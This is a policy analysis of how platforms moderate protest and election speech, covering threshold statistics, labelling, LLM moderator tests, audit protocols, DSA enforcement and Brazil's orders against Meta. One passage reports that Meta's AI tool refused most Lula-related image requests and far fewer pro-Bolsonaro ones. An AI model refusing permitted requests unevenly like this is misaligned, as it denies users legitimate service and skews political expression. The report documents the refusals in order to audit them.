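Error rates are a better starting point than precision for a duty not to discriminate. The duty protects the person who posts, and someone who has broken no rule should not face a higher risk of removal because of the language they write in. Recall matters too, because the platform should be equally likely to catch threats against people in either language. Precision mainly measures how far the platform can trust its own flags. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) draws a similar distinction between what matters to the decision-maker and what matters to the people judged.

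Bakalar and colleagues reject equal error rates as a default. They prefer to require the same real probability of a violation before acting on a post, whichever group it comes from. One reason is that a group that posts more harmless material, such as birthday greetings, can have a lower false positive rate even if its harmless political posts are just as likely to be wrongly flagged. Comparing only harmless posts about the protest would largely solve this problem. They also warn that moving thresholds to make the rates match can leave one group worse off without helping the other, which is a strong argument against equalising rates this way. Engineers who find a gap in error rates should instead look for its cause, such as too little training data in one dialect.

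Neither approach supports Meta's reported reason for using a lower threshold for Palestinians, which was that more of their comments broke the rules. Under the Facebook team's formula, the best threshold does not depend on how common violations are. Equalising error rates would usually mean a higher, more lenient threshold for the group with more violations. A lower threshold needs a different justification, such as evidence that a missed threat there is more likely to get someone killed.

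The size of the groups also matters. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, earlier version, 2016) points out that equal error rates overall can hide differences within subgroups. A platform could report the same error rate for Arabic and Hebrew while doing badly in Palestinian Arabic.

### Whose judgement goes into the labels?

All these calculations require someone to decide which posts are violations. If that person applies the company's rules, as in Meta's tests, a model trained on the labels learns to repeat the rights errors in those rules. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, worry that language models will determine what stays online "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core".

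One solution is to ask labellers whether each post breaks the written rule and whether restricting it would meet the law's three-part test. If a post breaks the rule but restricting it would fail the test, the restriction would probably be a rights error. The company should use these cases to change the rule and then relabel the training data. If it trained the model to ignore the rule instead, users could not tell from the published rule what they were allowed to post.

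Labellers will disagree, as the Arab annotators of removed Facebook posts did even with the same summary of the rules. Many systems reduce such disagreement to a single label by majority vote, so a post that six people out of ten would remove gets the same label as one that all ten would remove. Keeping the share of votes preserves the difference. With an 80% threshold for removal, the first post would stay up and the second would come down. But a split vote may mean that the rule is unclear, so the share is not quite a probability that the post breaks it. If ten trained people cannot agree on what a rule forbids, an ordinary user is unlikely to know.

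The choice of labellers can change the result as much as the threshold does. A panel judging protest slogans needs people who speak the dialect and know the movement, as well as people from the groups a slogan might threaten, because either set of people alone could be wrong in a predictable direction.

Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate how strict labellers are from how well they can tell violations from harmless posts. Suppose half the posts in a test are violations. One labeller wrongly flags 20% of the harmless posts and misses 5% of the violations, while another wrongly flags 5% and misses 20%. Both are right 87.5% of the time and are equally good at telling the posts apart. But under this method, the first acts as if missing a violation were about 2.7 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless post, and the second weighs them the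 other way round. The Facebook team checked labels against the judgment of an expert applying the written policy, so they would need different experts to find a problem with the policy itself this way.

Precision is a poor target whatever labels a company uses, because the company can raise it by removing fewer posts. In the invented example of a march with 10,000 posts, a higher threshold raised precision from 62% to 91%. But with A = 4 and B = 6, total harm rose from 632 to 640, because the harm from missing more violations outweighed the benefit of removing fewer harmless posts. The company could report a large improvement even though the people affected were no better off overall.

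### Attempts to teach models the law

Giving a model human rights texts does not reliably make it more protective of speech. In *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, Vargas Penagos (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements from ten European Court of Human Rights cases. The court had protected the speech in five of them. The models decided whether to remove each statement under Facebook's hate speech rules, first with those rules alone and then with different legal standards added to the instructions.

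| Instructions | GPT-3.5 would remove | GPT-4 would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's hate speech rules | 46% | 70% |
| The same, with the six Rabat factors | 95% | 64% |
| The same, with the Court's hate speech principles | 83% | 90% |
| Facebook's rules, three sets of legal standards and Facebook's newsworthiness exception | 45% | 47% |

With the Rabat factors, GPT-3.5 would have removed 91% of the statements that the Court had protected. With the newsworthiness exception, its false positive rate fell to 38%, though it also failed to answer a fifth of the time. Most of the added standards describe how to recognise hate speech, and a long description of hate speech may make a model more likely to find it. The instructions need to explain equally well what the law protects.

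Both models generally chose to remove the transcript of an interview in which a Danish journalist, Jens Jersild, let young racists describe their views, although the Court had protected the journalist. A customised version of GPT-4, with Facebook's rules and two of the Court's documents, kept it up once the text explained who was speaking. One of its explanations cited the Jersild judgment, so it may have recognised the case. The test is most useful as a warning about the instructions given to models. Ten cases are too few for reliable percentages, the models are now old, and speech that should not lead to a criminal conviction may still break a platform's reasonable rules.

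A newer model reasons more fully but is not clearly better at predicting the Court's rulings. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 free-expression cases and asked whether the state had violated the right. Without special guidance, it was right 82% of the time. When it was also given an expert's step-by-step account of the legal test, law students rated its reasoning higher (4.45 out of 5 instead of 3.95), but it got one fewer case right. Its accuracy was then 77%, the same as always answering "violation". Other language models asked to judge the reasoning agreed only weakly with the students, which is a reason not to let one model certify that another respects rights.

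Suzor and Nelson (2024) report the most favourable result in *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*. They gave GPT-4 Meta's hate speech policy and the posts from the Board's hate speech cases, and report that it came close to the Board's decisions and explanations in almost every case. But they developed their prompts on the same cases and did not test the prompts on a large separate set, so the result may not carry over to new posts. Suzor is a member of the Oversight Board.

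Using the Board's rulings as labels would correct some of Meta's mistakes, since the Board sometimes rejects Meta's reading of a rule. It would also copy the Board's weaknesses. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight*, criticises the Board for its limited independence and for applying human rights law selectively. Because the Board chooses unusual and difficult cases, a model trained only on its rulings would also learn little about ordinary posts.

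Other researchers have built parts of a possible system without training them on human rights law. *xList-Hate* (2026) breaks the decision into a checklist, including whether the speaker endorses a hateful statement or merely quotes it. That question would help with news reports and posts that share abuse to condemn it. *Case as Judge* (2026) retrieves similar past decisions and judges a new post by a vote among them. On comments from three Reddit communities, it reached 87–90% precision and 90–92% recall, while a model shown a few examples managed 65–71% precision. A platform could fill such a system with carefully reasoned rulings on protest slogans, but the system would repeat any mistakes in them.

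What the model is asked to judge also matters. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that some models flagged harmless text about events when told to judge the surface appearance of sensitive expressions. A protest moderator should instead assess what the speaker is calling on people to do and whether anyone is likely to do it.

### Emergency settings that expire

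Unrest can justify a lower threshold for removing posts because it raises the harm of leaving up a call to violence, which a crowd may act on within the hour. But it also raises the harm of wrongly removing legitimate speech, because people need news and warnings, and a video restored next month may be useless to them. If both harms double, the threshold should stay the same. A platform that wants to lower it has to explain why the first harm has grown proportionally more than the second.

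It could do so in a public notice that names one rule, one place and an end date. For example, the notice could read: "From 6 p.m. on 3 May to 6 p.m. on 6 May, we will remove posts from the capital if they are at least 50% likely to break our rule against calls to violence, instead of the usual 80%. We are treating a missed call to violence as equal to a wrongful removal, instead of a quarter as bad." The notice should apply to every language used in the capital, unless the platform publishes evidence for treating them differently.

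When the period ends, the software should return to the old threshold automatically, unless a named official extends the change and publishes the reasons. The return should be automatic because companies forget to reverse such changes, or delay. Meta was still using its lowered thresholds two months after the October 2023 attack. Once the old threshold is back, the platform should recheck every post it removed with a score between 50% and 80%, restore the harmless ones and cancel any strikes they led to. Entries added to a matching bank during the emergency should expire too, or the software will keep deleting copies under a standard that no longer applies.

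Publishing the setting might help people who want to incite violence stay just below the threshold, but the risk is limited because users do not see the scores their posts receive. If the exact threshold proved useful to them, the platform could publish the rule, place and dates immediately and the threshold later. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires crisis response mechanisms for very large platforms, as Vargas Penagos notes, so EU regulators could ask for such notices under that duty.

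## How can such a system be audited?

An auditor of protest moderation needs a fair sample of posts, including deleted ones, and people who understand the slogans well enough to judge them. Only the platform has the deleted posts, so outsiders can run only weaker tests unless it cooperates. EU law now requires some cooperation, and in October 2026 a Brazilian court demanded more during an election.

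### Relabelling removed posts

To estimate precision, the auditor randomly samples posts that the platform removed under one rule in one language. Local speakers then judge whether each post broke the rule. The auditor should mix in posts that stayed up and hide which are which, because people who know a post was removed may look for a reason.

The number of posts needed, n, depends on the precision p and the margin of error m that the auditor will accept:

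n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

The 1.96 gives a range that should contain the true figure 95 times in 100. For a precision near 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or roughly 385, the figure mentioned earlier for testing language models. If precision is nearer 60%, the same margin requires about 1,025 posts.

An audit of three rules in four languages would need 12 samples of 385 posts each, or 4,620 posts in total. A worldwide sample like the one behind Meta's precision figures may contain very few posts in a small language. If 50 of 10,000 sampled posts were in Amharic, the margin of error for Amharic would be about 8 points either way.

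Comparing two languages takes more posts because both estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 91% and 85% precision, an auditor needs about 460 posts in each language. Detecting a difference between 91% and 88% takes about 1,640 in each.

Even a real difference in precision can mislead. In this invented example, the software looks better in Language 2:

| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
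|---|---|---|
| Harmless protest posts | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 85% | 91% |
| Harmless posts removed | 150 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 0.15% | 0.30% |

But a harmless post in Language 2 is twice as likely to be removed. To detect this, the auditor also needs the total number of protest posts in each language, which the platform can count.

### Finding what stayed up

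Measuring recall, the share of violating posts that the platform catches, requires a random sample of all posts, taken at upload, before the platform removes any. If 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 10,000 contains about 10 violations. If the platform caught eight of those 10, its true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 violations, or about 246,000 sampled posts. Reviewing those posts at 30 seconds each is about a year's work for one person. Meta had no measure of missed violations when BSR reviewed its handling of the May 2021 crisis.

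An auditor can save work by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Suppose people publish a million posts during a protest and the platform removes 1,000 of them.

| Group | Posts | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 800 |
| Left up, high classifier score | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 180 |
| Left up, low classifier score | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | Between 0 and about 594 |

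The last figure is a range because finding no violations in a sample of n posts is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3/n. If the low-scoring group contains no violations, recall is 82%. If it contains 594, the upper limit, recall is 51%. Lowering that limit to 59 would take 50,000 labels instead of 5,000.

An audit that skips low-scoring posts can miss serious violations, because a classifier that can't read a font or dialect may give a low score to a call to kill. Local speakers can also search for threatening phrases they know. This finds more violations per hour, but it doesn't give an overall violation rate because the searchers miss phrases they haven't heard of.

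### Paired posts

Random samples can show that a platform removes more posts from one side, but this may be because the two sides post different things. To isolate the effect of a name or a language, an auditor can give the system pairs of posts that are otherwise the same, such as "Sweep the northerners out!" and "Sweep the southerners out!"

Suppose the system treats both posts the same way in 460 of 500 pairs. In 30 pairs it removes only the northern version, and in 10 only the southern one. If the system had no preference, a split at least this uneven among those 40 pairs would occur by chance about once in 450 tests. Pairing also requires fewer posts, since detecting a difference of this size takes about 390 pairs, compared with about 880 posts on each side for two separate random samples.

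Fair pairs are hard to write. If someone burned northern-owned shops last week, the two slogans are not equally dangerous, and a good moderator might treat them differently. A literal Hebrew translation of a Palestinian slogan may be a sentence nobody would chant. People who know both sides should approve each pair before the auditor runs it and write down any difference in treatment they would consider justified.

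### Fixed tests and replayed protests

A fixed test suite is a set of posts with agreed answers that engineers run whenever they change a model, threshold or instruction. It could include the Iranian slogan, the Colombian police cartoon and the British call to smash mosques, along with many less famous posts. A suite is good for catching old mistakes that an update has brought back. If a suite has 300 posts and the system gets them all right, its error rate on similar posts is probably below 1%. But next month's slogans may not be similar, and a company that knows which posts are in the suite can train its model on them. The auditor should therefore keep part of the suite secret and replace it regularly.

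An auditor can replay the archived posts from a protest, feeding them to the current software in their original order with only the news and reviewer instructions available at each moment. This tests more of the system than a list of separate posts does, because it can show how thresholds, matching banks and spam filters would have acted together during a surge. The auditor can also repeat the replay with a different threshold and compare how many slogans are removed and how many threats are caught.

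A replay needs the posts the platform deleted at the time, the timing of each upload and enough account data to run the spam filters. Without the deleted posts, the archive would contain mostly speech that an earlier system had allowed. The replay also cannot reproduce people's reactions, such as protesters inventing a new hashtag after the software removes one. The protest should also be more recent than the language model's training data.

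### Testing from outside

Auditors can use test accounts without the company's help. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes how the organisation submitted 15 Portuguese advertisements containing election disinformation to Facebook before the October election. Facebook's checks failed to catch more than half of them, and Amnesty made sure that none went live. The test shows that the checks had a serious gap but gives only a rough idea of its size. If eight of the 15 passed the checks, the true failure rate for such advertisements could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

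The checks on advertisements may also differ from those on ordinary posts. Ordinary posts are harder to test because an auditor cannot responsibly publish a real call to violence to see whether the platform removes it. Harmless slogans are safer, but the platform may treat a new account with no friends as a bot, so a removal might have little to do with the words. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking established users to post the slogans, if they can do so safely.

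### What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals give auditors many disputed decisions to examine, but users choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If half the wronged users appeal, along with a tenth of the others, there are 140 appeals and 50 succeed, or 36%. If the wronged users lose hope and only a tenth of them appeal, 10% of appeals succeed, even though the software made the same mistakes.

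This makes the EU's totals hard to interpret. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions directly with platforms, which reversed about 30% of them.

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Act. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers some 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Where the Centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the default decisions as platform mistakes would raise that figure to 88%.

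The Centre disagreed with 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations and 12 of 20 under rules on violence and crime. These rules matter a lot at protests, but the samples are small and come from people who thought the platform's decision was wrong. The Centre also reviewed 1,433 complaints about reported hate speech that platforms had left up, compared with 77 about posts removed as hate speech. That ratio reflects who files complaints and which content platforms supply, so it doesn't show that missed hate speech is almost 19 times as common as wrongful removal.

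User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Some of them work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing the system is useful. They also disclose that, in disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected to see the material, 66% of its decisions were based on missing information.

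Dispute bodies are better at finding a recurring mistake than at measuring how common it is. Appeals Centre Europe judges decisions mainly by the platform's own policies, so it will usually catch decisions that misapply those policies but miss ones that follow them and still violate users' rights. Its decisions take 65 days on average and do not bind the platforms. User Rights, another dispute body, calculated that TikTok's final handling of posts matched its conclusions almost 90% of the time, and Meta's about 13%. RTÉ reported that the Appeals Centre complained that platforms had rejected or ignored its decisions on harmful posts.

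### What the EU can compel

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these platforms must assess how their services, including their moderation systems, could damage free expression, elections or public security, and then reduce those risks.

The European Commission can challenge a weak risk assessment. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 3 December that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, which had remained largely unchanged through its first four annual reports. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The case concerns harmful material that Meta left up, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that lists wrongful removal of protest posts as a risk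 every year and never measures it.

In a crisis, the Commission can order these platforms to assess whether their services contribute to a serious threat and to take proportionate measures against it. An order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The threat must affect public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it, so a massacre of protesters in Tehran would not normally qualify. The platform chooses the measures and reports on them to the Commission, but the Act does not require it to publish any threshold it changes.

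Each platform must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties under the Act, and must publish the results. The audit can include testing moderation systems, but the Act sets no minimum sample for each language or rule. A platform could therefore receive a favourable opinion even if no one had rechecked how protest slogans were labelled.

The Commission's public database of moderation decisions covers far more cases in much less detail. Platforms must submit a statement for each restriction, including the reason and whether software detected the post or made the decision. Researchers can use the database to spot a sudden rise in removals during a week of protests. It does not contain the posts, so researchers cannot use it to check whether the removals were right.

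Researchers need the posts themselves, and the Act gives them two ways to get data. They can request access to public data, and Verdict reported that since 29 October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to seek non-public data from the largest platforms. In principle, non-public data includes deleted posts. National regulators vet the applications, and the research must concern risks within the EU. A study of how Instagram treats Persian speakers in Germany might qualify, and its results could be relevant to people in Iran who write the same slogans.

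Platforms have been slow to open even their public data. In 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). It also criticised Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and appealing decisions. Meta denied breaking the law. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

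The Commission has since accepted commitments from Meta to make reporting and complaints easier (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Euronews reported this on 3 December, more than 13 months after the preliminary finding (*Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026). Simpler complaints should help individual users, but they will also change who appeals, so appeal success rates from before and after the change will not be comparable.

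### Brazil's order to prove equal treatment

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) began asking platforms for information before the 2026 campaign, and in July it issued detailed rules on compliance plans (TSE, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil’s Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?*, platforms with more than 5 million users in Brazil had to describe, among other things, how they identify coordinated fake activity.

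On 10 October, President Lula's campaign asked the court to act against Meta, accusing it of restricting Lula's posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Five days later the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, Wallace reported. On 19 October Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave the company 24 hours to prove that it was complying. He also demanded reports in Portuguese and threatened to double the fine, according to Macia (2026) in *Ministro do TSE dá 24 horas para Meta comprovar igualdade entre candidatos*.

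The 17 orders required Meta, among other things, to stop demoting political posts about either candidate except where the law allowed it, to have people review restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts, and to apply the same criteria to both candidates in its Meta AI tool.

Meta's own data showed that, before the company made corrections, the tool refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1% of requests relating to Lula, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*. These figures count refusals to create images and do not directly measure which posts Meta removed. Users may also have asked for different kinds of image for each man. Testing the tool with a hundred pairs of requests, identical except for the name, would have shown how much of the gap came from the name.

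Lula won the runoff on 25 October. On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, charging 500,000 a day for three days and 1 million a day for six. At the exchange rate Wallace used, the fine equals about four minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue. In *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the TSE criticised Meta for late and incomplete answers, some in a foreign language and others giving only totals or general assurances. About a fifth of the records in Meta's report on suspended advertisements were incomplete.

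The court fined Meta for failing to comply fully with the orders. It did not find that Meta had deliberately favoured a candidate, and *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (Richter, 2026) reports that the court is still investigating. Meta calls the accusation false and argues that outside analyses ignored differences between the campaigns' online strategies and counted repeated views of videos.

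The court got answers within days, while the Commission's cases take months or years. But the court's fast procedure did not allow for expert testing, so the judges relied on documents, many of which Meta had written. They also kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms sealed, even from Lula's campaign. A court that wants proof of equal treatment during an election needs a test prepared in advance and independent people ready to run it.

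### A protocol for one protest

Suppose people are planning a week of marches in a capital where residents post in two languages. The auditor and the platform would first publish what they will measure and how many posts they will sample, so that neither can switch to a more favourable measure later. The auditor would then run the fixed tests and paired posts, and brief the labellers on the protest slogans.

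**What to log.** For every post it removes, hides, demotes or covers with a warning, the platform would record the post's language, the rule applied, the times of upload and action, and the number of views. If software made the decision, the platform would also record the matching-bank entry, or the classifier's version, score and threshold, or the LLM reviewer's version, instructions and verdict. If a person made it, the platform would record the verdict, the reason and whether the reviewer understood the dialect. The log would also include appeals, government requests, spam blocks and account suspensions. No Kings lost its account without any finding that a post broke a rule, so a log limited to posts would not have recorded the error.

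**What to keep.** The platform would draw a random sample of posts at upload and keep copies of everything it restricted.

| Material | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Restricted posts and posts from suspended accounts, with their logs | 12 months |
| Random sample of posts drawn at upload | Until the final report, and no longer than six months |
| Possible evidence of killings or torture | 10 years in a separate archive, with a review every two years |
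| Posts that users delete themselves | Not kept; the log records only that a sampled post disappeared |

Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes for six months after a removal and may take up to three months to decide, so a 12-month retention period leaves some time for the audit to use the result. Evidence of serious crimes needs to be kept longer because investigations often begin years later.

Five dialect speakers, chosen and paid by the auditor, would label each removed post in the audit sample without seeing the platform's decision or each other's answers. Some would come from the movement and some from groups its slogans might threaten. They would apply the written rule, and lawyers would apply the three-part human rights test, so that the auditor could count rule errors and rights errors separately. The auditor would also report how often the labellers disagreed.

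Every day, the labellers would check 100 random removals in each language. Finding 20 or more mistakes in a language's sample would be a reasonable trigger for a change. They would find that many on only about one day in 500 if 90% of removals were correct, but on about nine days in 10 if that share had fallen to 75%.

| Finding | Response within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 20 or more of the day's 100 removals were wrong | Stop automatic removal under the rule causing most mistakes and send those posts to people, most dangerous first |
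| Three successful appeals against one matching-bank entry | Suspend the entry and recheck every copy it removed |
| A call to violence is still up | Remove it, search for similar posts and find out why the system missed it |
| Paired posts get different treatment without a good reason | Correct the instructions and run the pairs again |
| A rule requires the removal of protected speech | Suspend that part of the rule and publish the change |

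The first response could leave some incitement online until a reviewer sees it. The platform should therefore have extra reviewers ready before the march and restore automatic removal once a new sample gives acceptable results.

During the protest, the platform would publish each change to a threshold or rule. Within 30 days, the auditor would publish a report giving precision, false positive rates and a range for recall, by language and rule. It would use at least 460 removed posts for each combination of language and rule, or all of them if there were fewer. The report would also give the number of demotions, suspended accounts and government requests, and how long the platform took to restore wrongly removed posts. The platform could reply to the report but could not delay or edit it.

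### Privacy, gaming and cost

An archive of deleted protest posts would help police who are looking for protesters. TikTok has argued that loosening its safeguards to give researchers access could conflict with EU data protection law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. YouTube also raised data protection in its response to the Appeals Centre's first report, according to Courthouse News.

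Companies have an interest in making this argument, but the danger is real. Auditors can reduce it by removing account names, encrypting the archive, storing it outside the country and letting labellers view posts without downloading them. They cannot remove every identifying detail, because labellers may need to see a face or a street to understand a post. Employing local labellers may also be too dangerous in a country like Myanmar. People in exile are safer, but they may not know the newest slang. Auditors should accept less certain results rather than put anyone at risk.

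A company could also behave better when it knows an auditor is watching. Random samples from ordinary operation are harder to game than a fixed test, if the log is complete. Auditors can check the log by asking users to donate their removal notices and looking for those removals in it. If 200 people send notices and 20 of the removals are missing, the log is incomplete. A company might also relabel content removals as spam or security actions, which is another reason to include those actions in the audit.

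Labelling is fairly cheap. A sample of 460 removed posts for each combination of three rules and two languages contains 2,760 posts. If five labellers each judged every post, at two minutes a judgement, they would need 460 hours in total. Screening 12,000 surviving posts twice, at 30 seconds each, would add 200 hours, and a week of daily checks would add 233. At $20 an hour, the total is about $18,000. Lawyers, engineers and secure storage would probably cost much more, and nobody could run this protocol for every protest. A regulator could require it whenever a platform lowers a threshold because of unrest or people have been killed. It could also choose some other protests at random, so that companies cannot predict which ones an auditor will examine.

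### Who pays the auditor?

Under the Digital Services Act, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits the other work an auditor may do for the company, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. An audit paid for by the company can still be useful. Meta paid BSR, for example, and BSR reported that the company had harmed Palestinians' rights.

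It would be safer for a regulator to choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on platforms. The EU already charges the largest platforms an annual fee for supervision, so it has a way to collect the money. But a government that shoots protesters should not choose who audits the removal of their videos, so in those cases an international body or a group of universities would have to appoint the auditors.
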